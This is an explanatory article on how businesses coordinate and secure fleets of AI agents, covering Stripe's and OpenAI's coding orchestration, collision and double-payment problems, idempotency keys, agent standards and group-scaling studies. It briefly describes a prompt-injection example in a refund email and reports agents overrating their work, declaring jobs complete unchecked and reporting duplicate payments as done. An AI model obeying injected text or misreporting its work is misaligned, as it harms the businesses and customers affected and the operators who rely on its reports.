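# Running a business with many AI agents: how operators coordinate and secure them, and what has gone wrong

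## What does it mean to run a business with many AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing and taking actions with tools. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as one that sends an email, queries a database or makes a payment. Developers began deploying agents widely in late 2023, after OpenAI gave its models a standard way to request a function call. In late 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to outside software. By 2026 some businesses were giving large parts of their work to many agents at once, in software development, customer service, sales, purchasing and shopkeeping.

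The operator is the business or person that runs the agents and is responsible for what they do. All of an operator's agents together are its fleet. A fleet creates problems that a single chatbot does not. Two agents may change the same file, one may pass a mistake to another, and staff may not have time to review everything the agents did.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer emails an online shop to say that a kettle arrived cracked and to ask for a refund. The email goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model its tools, memory, instructions and limits. The harness combines the email with the shop's refund policy, a description of each available tool and any stored notes about the customer, then sends it all to the model as one long text.

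The model can only produce text and has no connection of its own to the shop's database, so it writes a short structured request to call the order-lookup tool with the order number from the email. The harness recognises the request, checks that this agent may use that tool, and makes the call with a credential, a digital key that identifies the agent to the order system and determines what the agent may see or change. The order system returns a record showing a $42 kettle, delivered four days ago, with no earlier refund. The harness adds the record to the text and runs the model again.

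On this second pass the model applies the policy and requests the refund tool, giving the order number and the amount. The operator may have added an approval gate here, which holds an action until a person or a separate check allows it. A shop might let refunds under $100 through and hold larger ones for an employee to approve. The payment system sends back a confirmation, and on the third pass the model reads it and writes a reply to the customer. The model requests nothing further, so the harness treats the job as finished. The harness also saves a line about the refund to memory, a file or database that outlasts the run, because a new run next month would otherwise start with no record of this one.

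The loop also explains several security terms. The shop's policy and the customer's email reach the model as one stream of text, so a dishonest customer can add a sentence ordering a refund of every purchase since January, and the model may obey it. This is called prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent takes it as an instruction. The harm depends largely on what the agent's credential allows. Least privilege is the rule that each agent gets only the access its current task needs, so the refund agent can refund this order but cannot open the payroll. An operator can first test the agent on strange emails in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from live systems, with invented orders and a payment tool that moves no money.

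Businesses have automated refunds for decades without AI agents. A programmer writes rules in advance, such as paying a refund if the customer ticked "damaged" and the order is less than 30 days old. Robotic process automation, software that replays a fixed series of clicks and form entries, works in much the same way. In a case the programmer did not foresee, the script stops or makes the same mistake every time. An agent can handle such cases, for example when a customer received a kettle as a gift and has lost the receipt. But nobody specifies the agent's steps in advance, and it may respond to the same email with different actions on different days.

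### Three arrangements

The simplest fleet is many copies of one agent, each with a task that does not depend on the others, such as handling one of a thousand refund emails. The copies may settle two identical complaints differently, whereas a script would treat them the same way, and one correction to its code would fix every run. Because the copies share a model and instructions, an email that fools one has a good chance of fooling the rest.

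In another arrangement, an orchestrator, which can be a program or an agent, hands out tasks to agents with different specialities and collects the results. One agent might read the complaint, another check the order for fraud, and another write the reply. *Agents in the Wild* (Yang, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a conference tutorial by researchers from Georgetown University and several companies, reports that finance systems usually have one agent that plans, one that executes and one that verifies. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents tended to overrate their own output, so testers paired the worker agent with a critic agent. The critic opens the finished files and checks them against the client's brief, and the worker revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out.

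Older workflow software also passes a case from one worker to the next, but it follows a flowchart that a person drew and uses forms whose fields have fixed meanings. An orchestrating agent can plan the steps during the job, and it passes work on as written instructions that the next agent has to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's strongest public model, describes tests in which the model coordinated hundreds of subagents, and in some cases more than a thousand.

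Standing agents are the arrangement most like a staff. Each holds a role, such as purchasing, pricing or answering customers, for weeks or months, and they send each other messages, with or without a manager agent. Conventional software can also run continuously, as when a stock program orders more kettles whenever the count falls below twenty, but a programmer fixed both the message and the response. A standing agent can start work that nobody requested, and it acts on notes it wrote earlier, so its behaviour in week six depends partly on what it recorded in week two. The operator therefore can't predict what a group of these agents will do next by reading the code. Many operations mix the arrangements, with a standing agent that starts a hundred short-lived copies when it needs them.

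Both large companies and very small ones run many agents. Stripe, which processes payments for other businesses, has agents write changes to its software. The team that makes Kiro, a coding tool from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, uses agents in its own work. OpenAI and other AI laboratories run many agents on their own code and research. Some firms of a few people have more agents than staff.

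Companies use the word "agent" loosely, though, so counts of agents need care. *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025) reported that each of the 250,000 store associates at the American home-improvement chain Lowe's has an "agent companion" with extensive product knowledge. A companion is an agent in the sense defined above if it can act, for example by reserving paint, but it is closer to a chatbot if it only answers questions. Chandhu Nair, the Lowe's executive in charge of data and AI, compared building agents to "hiring a whole bunch of people without an HR function", because the company had no proper way to map its agents.

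### How common these operations are

The most reliable figures come from government statisticians and cover AI of every kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a U.S. Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a range of 17% to 20% for December to May. The share of firms that run many agents is presumably much lower.

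Consultants' surveys report much higher use of AI. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 people McKinsey surveyed between May 4 and June 8, 2026 said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Much of the gap comes from who answered. The Census Bureau samples from all American firms, most of which are small, whereas 36% of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Gaps this large are normal in surveys of AI use. A Federal Reserve note (2026) cites a comparison of 16 surveys whose estimates of AI adoption at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

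McKinsey's survey is still the most useful one on agents, because it defines them as systems that plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, and it separates experimenting, piloting and scaling. Among large organisations, 40% of respondents reported scaling agents somewhere in the business, up from 27% a year earlier, while the figure for smaller ones stayed at 22%. The shares are much lower within any single function, at 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. So a typical large adopter uses agents in only one or two parts of the company. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a reason to show that adoption is growing, but it also reported that the share of respondents who see any effect of AI on company profits had not risen in a year.

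Deloitte, another consultancy with the same interest, came closest to counting orchestrated fleets. It surveyed 501 senior business leaders in the United States between April and June 2026. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 42% were testing small numbers of agents, 43% were expanding their use, and 15% had scaled, orchestrated systems of many agents. Those shares add up to 100%, so the 15% is probably a share of companies already using agents. Many of those companies used their fleets for low-risk work with low returns.

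Vendors' own surveys deserve less weight. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, surveyed 500 senior executives and found that 65% already used agents and all planned to expand that use in 2026. A sample with no doubters is weak evidence about business in general. The security company Rubrik also has a product to sell, but its figures are less optimistic. Dev Rishi, its general manager for AI, met executives from 180 companies in the second half of 2025. Gerut reports that about half of the companies were still prototyping, a quarter were moving prototypes into regular use, 13% were scaling, and none had reached what Rishi called autonomous AI.

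### Pilots, supervised agents and agents that act alone

A company can use an agent widely and still have a person approve everything it does, so adoption figures do not show how much agents do unsupervised. The research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue about five categories of AI. For each category, between 54% and 59% said their teams' systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). But the categories include predictive models and robotic process automation, so a script that files invoices would count. The respondents were also managers describing what they believed their teams were running.

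Questions about agents alone produce lower numbers. In a survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries by Tata Consultancy Services, an IT services company, only 10% said their organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions without human approval, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*. HFS Research and the outsourcing company Genpact found that nearly 80% of 545 senior executives ran their agents in assisted or supervised modes, with people approving the main decisions.

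Companies may be becoming more cautious, at least about software. In VentureBeat's August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 56% of respondents said they let some changes go into live systems on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Company policies seldom change that much in a month, so part of the drop may come from a different set of respondents. Both figures also combine what companies do now with what they plan to do.

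*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides the best look inside working systems. The team was mostly academics at Berkeley and other universities, with co-authors at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Between April and November 2025, they surveyed 306 people who build agents, kept the answers about 86 systems in production or in pilots, and interviewed the developers of 20 systems, 14 in production and 6 in pilots. The paper's headline results therefore combine pilots with systems in production.

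Most of the systems studied had limited autonomy. Of the 60 whose builders answered the question, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. The kettle refund takes about three. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had set the sequence of tasks in advance and the agent worked within each step. One system that prepares insurance approvals for doctors always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another agent investigates software faults but has read-only access, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Only one of the 20 let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked only in a sandbox, with automatic tests before anything reached live systems.

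Developers said they deliberately gave up capability to keep control, because reliability was their main difficulty. Newer models did not always help, because an agent's instructions and tests come to fit one model's behavior and an upgrade could break a working system. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones.

Pan and colleagues started from their own professional network and distributed the survey at Berkeley events and online. Companies chose whether to take part, and the researchers warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates for the industry. Amazon, Google, IBM, Accenture and other companies with a stake in agents supported the work with gifts. The age of the data is a larger problem. The models that teams named included Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are several generations behind those on sale in December 2026. The ten-step limit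 describes what careful builders did in 2025, and some of them have surely loosened it since.

### What one agent can finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how far models have progressed by testing them on real freelance work. Its 240 projects include product designs, floor plans, animations and data analyses, most of them bought from freelancers who had done the job for a client. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

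In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of model alone can nearly double the share of work an operator gets done. Better harnesses account for some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. For the mid-2026 tests, the evaluators gave agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and the critic agent described above. They also capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project, not far below the median price of the human work.

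In those tests, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer, so an operator cannot divide the work simply by giving short jobs to agents and long ones to people. An automated judge, itself an agent, ranked the models in roughly the right order but accepted much work that a client would have rejected. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

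The index leaves out much of what business fleets do, including most customer service, sales and purchasing. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labour, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. A score of 41.3% means an agent working alone can finish about two in five of the index's commissions to a professional standard. It doesn't directly measure whether the same agent could handle refunds for a month without being persuaded to grant one it shouldn't.

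### Where the evidence comes from

Only a company's own developers have access to its fleet, so most of the detail on how fleets work comes from engineering posts in which developers describe a system they built. But they usually want to attract customers or recruits, and they choose which system to describe and which numbers to publish. A post may include how many code changes agents completed but leave out how many people spent their week repairing them.

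A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes made afterwards. It is more candid by design and often gives the sequence of events to the minute. Companies tend to publish one when customers have already noticed the damage or when there is a fix to announce. They rarely publish one for a failure that few people noticed, so readers can learn from postmortems how things go wrong but can't use them to estimate how often.

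Controlled studies can measure how often agents succeed or fail, because researchers set the conditions and count every outcome. But the studies simplify, using invented shops and tasks that an evaluator can score, and their results become outdated within months, as the climb from 2.5% to 41.3% shows. Governments and standards bodies have no product to sell, but their guidance mostly records what experts could agree that operators should do, without testing whether the advice works. It is also slow to produce, because the experts have to reach agreement first.

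Press reports cover incidents that no company would disclose voluntarily, but reporters favour dramatic cases and often depend on one side's account. Reporters can also change a finding when they repeat it. For example, Deloitte's own release, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), states that 61% of surveyed leaders expect most of the agents in use within four years to be generally autonomous, with people overseeing them. News Anyway reported instead that the 61% believe most of their business processes will run on agents with little or no human involvement.

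## How is work divided so that agents do not collide?

Two agents collide when they act on the same thing without taking account of each other, such as by editing the same file, answering the same customer or paying the same refund. Human colleagues avoid many such clashes by talking, but an agent has only the information that the software around it (its harness) supplies, so operators have to build coordination into that software.

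Most of the published detail comes from software teams, because they already had tools to keep human programmers from colliding. A team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Each programmer works on a separate copy, or branch, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main version. Automatic tests check the proposal, colleagues usually review it, and someone merges it. Coding agents at Stripe and OpenAI go through much the same stages.

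### Stripe's Minions

Stripe calls its coding agents minions. In *Minions*, a two-part post from February 2026, Stripe engineer Alistair Gray describes a typical run. An employee starts it by tagging the Minions app in a Slack conversation about a software change. The harness takes in the whole conversation, and ordinary code looks up the documents linked in it before the model starts.

The run then gets its own devbox, the kind of rented cloud computer Stripe's engineers were already using to write code. The company keeps a pool of devboxes running with a recent copy of its code, so a new one is ready within ten seconds. Minions on separate devboxes can't overwrite each other's files. The devboxes also have no connection to customer data or live services, so a minion can run commands there without asking permission.

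A blueprint, which is a program that sets the order of the steps, directs the rest. Some steps are ordinary code and others are agent loops. The agent decides what to do in the steps labelled "Implement task" and "Fix CI failures", while "Run configured linters" and "Push changes" involve no model. (A linter checks code for common mistakes, and pushing uploads the branch.) Stripe found that using ordinary code for small, predictable decisions saves money and gives the agent fewer chances to go wrong.

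The local checks take less than five seconds. After the upload, Stripe's continuous integration (CI) system, which tests every proposed change, picks the relevant tests from more than three million. It applies automatic fixes where they exist and sends other failures back to the minion for one more try. After a second round of tests, the branch goes to the employee whether or not it passed, because each round takes time and money and Gray expects diminishing returns from further rounds. The employee can give the minion more instructions, finish the work by hand, or open a pull request and ask another engineer to review it. Minions do not merge their own work, according to *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* (Vo, 2026), an account of a demonstration by the Stripe engineer Steve Kaliski.

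In the second part of the post, on February 19, Stripe reported merging over 1,300 pull requests a week that minions had written entirely, up from over 1,000 in the first part ten days earlier. The figure counts only changes that passed human review, so it is more meaningful than a count of code written. But Stripe did not publish how many runs failed, how many needed an engineer to finish them by hand, or what share of all its changes the 1,300 made up. A one-line repair to an unreliable test counts as much as a new feature, and Stripe's tickets for unreliable tests have a button that starts a minion. The figure also doesn't account for the hours reviewers spent or for merged changes that someone later had to undo. Kaliski expects review to become the scarce resource.

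### OpenAI's Symphony

A minion starts when an employee asks for something, whereas OpenAI's Symphony starts agents from a list of work. Symphony grew out of an experiment in writing software with no human-written code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team of three engineers, later seven, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build an internal product, starting in late August 2025. In five months, the agents produced about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests.

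At OpenAI, each change had its own working copy of the repository and its own running copy of the product, with separate logs that were deleted when the task ended. The team also divided the program into layers and wrote automatic checks that rejected any change that created a forbidden dependency between them. The error messages explained how to fix the problem, so the agent that caused it could do so. People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and other agents did most of the reviewing. Stripe's rule is much stricter, but its code handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year, while OpenAI's was for a trial product with hundreds of internal users. The OpenAI team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until it gave that job to agents too.

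The next limit was the engineers' attention. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) reports that most engineers could manage three to five Codex sessions at once before they began to forget which session was doing what. So they stopped assigning sessions by hand and let an orchestrator take work from the project board, where each task is a ticket.

The orchestrator is an ordinary program that reads the board every 30 seconds by default. It looks for tickets in an active state, such as "Todo" or "In Progress", and skips any that already have an agent. It also skips a "Todo" ticket while a ticket blocking it is unfinished. It sorts the rest by priority, then age, and starts agents until it reaches a limit, normally ten. Each ticket has its own folder, where its agent starts work.

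The agent itself usually updates the ticket on the board, adding comments and links to its pull requests. A successful run may leave the ticket in "Human Review" rather than "Done". The orchestrator keeps its own list of claimed tickets, each of which either has an agent running or is waiting for a retry. Only the orchestrator can change this list, so it won't give the same ticket to two agents. If a person cancels a ticket, the orchestrator stops its agent at the next check.

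When an agent crashes, the orchestrator waits 10 seconds before the first retry and doubles the wait for each subsequent retry, up to five minutes. If an agent shows no activity for five minutes, the orchestrator stops it and schedules a retry. The new run uses the same folder, so half-finished work survives. The specification's settings don't limit the number of retries, whereas Stripe limits test rounds to two. If the orchestrator restarts, it uses the board and the folders to determine what to do. However, it keeps its list of claims only in memory, so two orchestrators running on one board could still assign two agents to the same ticket.

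Nobody watches these agents as they work, so they have to return evidence along with the code. Symphony's users call this "proof of work", and it can include a video of the new feature running in the real product. According to *Building Symphony*, when an agent goes badly wrong, the engineer who built the system rewrites the ticket and moves it to a state named "Rework", which tells the agent to start again with a different approach. For one large migration, Symphony produced a plan for review, then split the job into more than 20 tickets, in phases that each unlocked the next.

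Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that merged pull requests rose by 500%, to six times the earlier number, on some OpenAI teams in the first three weeks. They do not name the teams or give the starting numbers, so the rise could have been from 5 a week to 30 or from 50 to 300. Three weeks is also a short period, and according to the post, Symphony made it easy to try speculative changes, some of which may have added to the count. OpenAI sells Codex, the agent that Symphony runs.

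According to the post, engineers could no longer correct an agent halfway through, and some results missed the point completely. Engineers still had to work directly with an agent on problems that were ambiguous or needed strong judgement. An early version only let agents implement a task and move it through fixed stages. This proved too restrictive, so the team gave agents broader goals and more tools.

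*Building Symphony* describes a failed trial in which the system's builder tested it under load on a simple to-do app that had not received the preparation given to OpenAI's main repository. One ticket told an agent to keep checking the board and filing feature requests forever, and other agents picked up the requests. The orchestrator worked normally, but the agents constantly broke each other's work, got stuck resolving conflicts and struggled to get the app running at all. Giving every ticket its own agent and folder was not enough to prevent this, because the tickets all changed the same small program.

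### Dividing the work and putting it back together

The trial shows why an operator has to divide the work carefully before assigning it. Giving each task one owner prevents two agents from doing the same job, but their separate jobs can still interfere with each other. Symphony's blocking rule handles conflicts that someone can foresee. For example, its agents waited for a migration to the build tool Vite to finish before they upgraded React, the library used to build the product's screens.

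Separate workspaces prevent some collisions, but others appear when the work is merged. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) looked at repositories where agents had several pull requests open at once and tried to merge one pair from each. The pair conflicted in 19.8% of 601 cases where the same agent product had written both requests, and in 41.7% of 115 cases where different products had. The two groups came from different repositories, so differences between the projects may explain some of the gap. Often the two agents had edited the same lines, but in about 42% of the conflicts one had deleted a file that the other changed, or both had created the same new file with different contents.

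These figures include only conflicts that the merging software can detect in the text. Two changes can merge cleanly and still fail together, as when one agent adds a required input to a function and another writes new code that calls the function without that input. Agents can also collide outside the repository. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes two agents that each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own tests. Running each task on a separate machine, as Stripe does, prevents this kind of collision, but using separate folders on one machine may not.

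Operators therefore treat merging as regular work. In *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), an employee of the credit card company Imprint reports merging 170 pull requests in their busiest seven days. Agents on the company's cloud harness wrote 153 of them. Imprint had found that staff running agents on laptops lost track of tasks and spent more effort than expected on merge conflicts, review comments and failed tests. The cloud harness starts an agent whenever a conflict, comment or failed test appears. Symphony similarly resolves conflicts and retries unreliable tests until a change is ready to merge.

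All this depends on a record of the work that every agent can consult. Imprint's earliest bottleneck was a lack of well-structured tickets, and in June 2026 the whole company moved its tickets into one system that staff and agents could both use. OpenAI's team put its plans and design decisions in the repository, because an agent cannot use an agreement that exists only in a chat thread or in someone's head. The team also tried putting all its instructions in one large file. That file took up context the agents needed for the task and soon went out of date, so the team replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that points to other documents.

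Handovers need a clear format for the same reason. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* lists cases in which agents didn't agree beforehand how their parts would fit together, or passed on information that was incomplete or too long to use. In one case, four agents wrote separate modules and the main agent declared the job complete without checking requirements it knew about. A useful handover lists the files or records involved, what the next agent may assume about them, and which checks have passed. Ordinary code can run those checks and block the handover if one fails, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Imprint handles its settings in a similar way. An agent can read any value and propose a change, an automatic check looks for safety problems, and a person with the right role approves the change.

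### When nobody can make a copy

A business cannot give each agent a private copy of its bank account or its live servers. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded how two agents can collide on a live system even when they have separate tasks and never change the same thing. A faulty update had left several services running the wrong software. Agent A had to find and repair them, while Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one service, using whatever software that service was running.

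Agent A listed the services and found three to repair. At 4.5 seconds Agent B read the faulty version number, and at 6.1 seconds it created a trial copy with that version. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list, which it had made before the trial copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was ready to serve customers with faulty software. If either agent had finished before the other began, the result would have been correct.

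Databases often prevent collisions with locks, which make others wait until one user has finished. Locks work poorly for agents, which read widely and may take minutes or hours on a task. In Lyu and colleagues' tests on ten sets of conflicting tasks, a standard locking method was only 4% faster than running the agents one at a time, and agents often got stuck waiting for each other. Their system, CoAgent, lets agents keep working and notifies an agent when something it has read changes. That agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one at a time, and nearly as accurate. However, it needs a way to undo writes that land in the wrong order, and emails and bank transfers may be impossible to undo. Running tasks that touch the same live records one at a time is slower but much simpler.

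### One refund, paid twice

Suppose the shop in the $42 kettle refund example again pays refunds by bank transfer, so each call to the payment tool makes a new transfer. Two copies of the refund agent, A and B, are looking for work. At 10:00:00 A reads the queue and finds refund 1187 with the status "open". A second later B reads the queue and also finds the refund open, because A has not changed the status yet. Both look up the order, see no earlier refund and request a transfer. By 10:00:30 the customer has $84. Both agents followed the shop's policy and checked for an earlier refund, but they both checked before either had paid.

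A claim on the task prevents two agents from working on it at once. When agents A and B both try to take refund 1187, each sends the queue a request such as "make A the owner of refund 1187 if it has no owner". The queue processes these requests one at a time, so if A's arrives first, it succeeds, B's fails, and B moves on to another refund. The check and the update have to be a single operation, because if the agents read the owner field and then wrote to it in a separate step, both could find it empty and claim the same refund.

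The claim also needs a time limit, say ten minutes, which A can extend while it is still working. Otherwise, if A crashed, no other agent could finish the refund. But a time limit can lead to a double payment. Suppose A claims the refund at 10:00 and sends the transfer at 10:01, and then its machine fails before the bank's confirmation arrives. The customer has the money, but the queue still lists the refund as unpaid. At 10:10 the claim expires and B takes over. If B pays, the customer again has $84. The same thing can happen without a crash if A is slow and sends its transfer after B has taken over.

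B could look for the transfer in the bank's records before paying. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Microsoft researcher Li (2026) tested how well this works by running nine models through 25,930 simulated tasks, such as billing customers and sending emails. Some requests were made to fail in ways that left the outcome unclear. When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always checked first and repeated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still in transit, they repeated it in 56% of cases, because a check found nothing yet.

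Even a careful agent cannot fully avoid this problem, because until a delayed payment arrives, the bank's records look the same as if it had failed. Suppose an agent always resends an apparently failed payment within time *T*, and the records take a further time λ to show a new payment. Li proves that if the original payment arrives later than *T* + λ, the agent will have paid twice. Waiting longer helps only if the payment service guarantees a maximum delay. In tests with delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour still produced duplicates in 16% of cases.

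The reliable remedy is a unique payment key, called an idempotency key. The shop's software creates the key "refund-1187" when the task enters the queue and attaches it to every attempt at that refund, whichever agent makes it. The payment service records each key it processes. If A's transfer went through before the crash, the service has already recorded the key when B's request arrives, so it returns the original result and sends no money. If A crashed before sending anything, B's request is the first with that key, and the payment goes ahead. B can make the same request in both cases without checking whether A's transfer went through.

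According to Stripe's payment documentation, *Idempotent requests*, the service returns an error if a second request has the same key but a different amount, perhaps because B decided to refund only $35. The service also saves failures, so repeating a request that ended in a server error returns the same error. Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and then treats any request with that key as new. A refund left unfinished over a weekend by a crash therefore still needs to be checked against the payment records or reviewed by a person.

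The key must be tied to the refund, not to the agent or the attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes software that checks the outcome before any retry and attaches a key built from the agent's identity, the action, its details and the approximate time. This works when the same agent retries immediately. But in the crash above, B has a different identity and arrives ten minutes later, so its key would be different and the shop would pay twice. Li found a similar mistake in two runs that ended in duplicates. In both, the agent made a new key for its retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

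When Li changed the simulated services so that every such action accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of cases without further prompting, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. When the harness attached the keys instead, 99% of tasks were done exactly once. The results show that a better model cannot replace a payment service that recognises repeats. They don't show how often a real fleet pays twice, because Li gave each task to a single agent and deliberately caused the faults.

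A payment key doesn't establish whether an agent still has permission to pay. *Permission to Retry* (2026) considers a case where a refund goes through but its confirmation is lost, and the requester then loses permission to make payments. The agent should always be able to look up the earlier payment, but it should need current approval to send another.

The operator also has to compare its own records with the payment service's, because agents rarely notice their duplicates. In 90% of Li's main test runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as complete. *TrustBound* (2026), a study of payments started by agents, tested simple programs that followed different rules after a lost reply. Retrying or asking for the status again produced no new evidence from the payment provider, and only programs that checked the provider's records could resolve a case on their own.

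### What MCP and A2A standardise

Two public standards cover parts of this coordination. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives tools a common format, so the refund agent can use an order system and a payment system from different suppliers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project called its July 2026 version the largest revision since launch. In that version, a server no longer keeps a session open for each agent. If the server needs to remember something between calls, it issues a reference that the agent includes in later calls, according to the Model Context Protocol list of changes. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* reports that an optional extension lets a tool return a reference to a slow task instead of an immediate result. If an operator saves these references in its queue, a replacement agent can pick up the job after a crash.

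A2A, short for Agent-to-Agent, is a standard for handing work from one agent to another, including an agent at a different company. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Its first stable version came out in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, A2A defines four things: a card that describes an agent and how to reach it, a task with an ID number and a state, the messages about the task, and the finished output. A shop's purchasing agent could read a supplier's card, ask for 200 kettles, follow the task from "submitted" to "completed" and receive an order confirmation. The purchasing agent would not see the supplier's model, tools or plan. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more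 than 150 organisations support the standard, but those organisations may not run their businesses on it.

Neither A2A nor MCP specifies which of the shop's agents owns refund 1187, how long a claim lasts or who approves the payment. A "completed" state in A2A means that the other agent has declared the task finished, and the operator still has to check the output. MCP lets a tool's maker label it as safe to repeat, but Li notes that the label is only a hint. Before relying on the label, an operator should send the same request twice in a sandbox and check that only one payment is made.

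## When do more agents help, and how do groups of them fail?

Agents that never interfere with each other can still produce worse work together than a single agent. Every agent makes some mistakes, and every handover is a chance to lose or distort information. Extra agents help most when the task divides cleanly and something catches most mistakes before they spread.

### How small errors add up

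Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the whole job. A 100-step job then succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, and the agent fixes every error caught, only 0.1% of steps still contain an error and the job succeeds about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰).

Both results assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at any other. In practice, errors cluster. An agent that misreads the refund policy early in one job may repeat the error over the next fifty steps, then complete another job without any mistakes. For the same overall error rate, clustering means that more than 37% of jobs are free of errors, but the rest contain many.

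Shared models mainly lower the 90% figure. A checker that runs on the same model as the worker is liable to misread the same sentence in the same way. If the checker can't detect half of the worker's errors and catches nine in ten of the others, 0.55% of steps still go wrong, and the job succeeds about 58% of the time. Voting has the same weakness. When three agents are each wrong in 10% of cases, independently, the majority is wrong in only 2.8%. If all three are wrong in the same cases, the majority is wrong in 10%, so the operator pays for two extra agents without gaining accuracy. Any AI review of AI work carries this risk when the models are similar, including an AI manager over AI staff, which Anthropic tried in its Project Vend shop.

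### One agent against four kinds of group

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT tested how much agents gain from working in groups. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. A revised version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, task set and way of arranging the agents.

Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group, usually with three working agents. In independent groups, each agent attempted the task separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised groups had an orchestrator that handed out subtasks and checked the results for up to five rounds. Decentralised groups debated for three rounds to reach a shared answer, and hybrid groups combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between workers. Every arrangement had the same tools and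 a matched computing budget, so a group could not do better just by using more computation.

The table gives average success rates across the models. The last column shows the change relative to one agent, so +81% for financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | One agent | Best kind of group | Change, worst to best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +57% to +81% |
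| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | −35% to +9% |
| Office work, such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | −11% to +6% |
| Computer administration by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −70% to −39% |

Over all six sets, the average change was −0.3%, so an operator who used groups for everything would have gained nothing.

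The logs help explain the spread. In a financial question about a merger, one agent could follow news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third studied the effect on operations. The orchestrator combined three sets of findings that a single agent would have had to gather one after another. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents also used computing budget they needed for planning.

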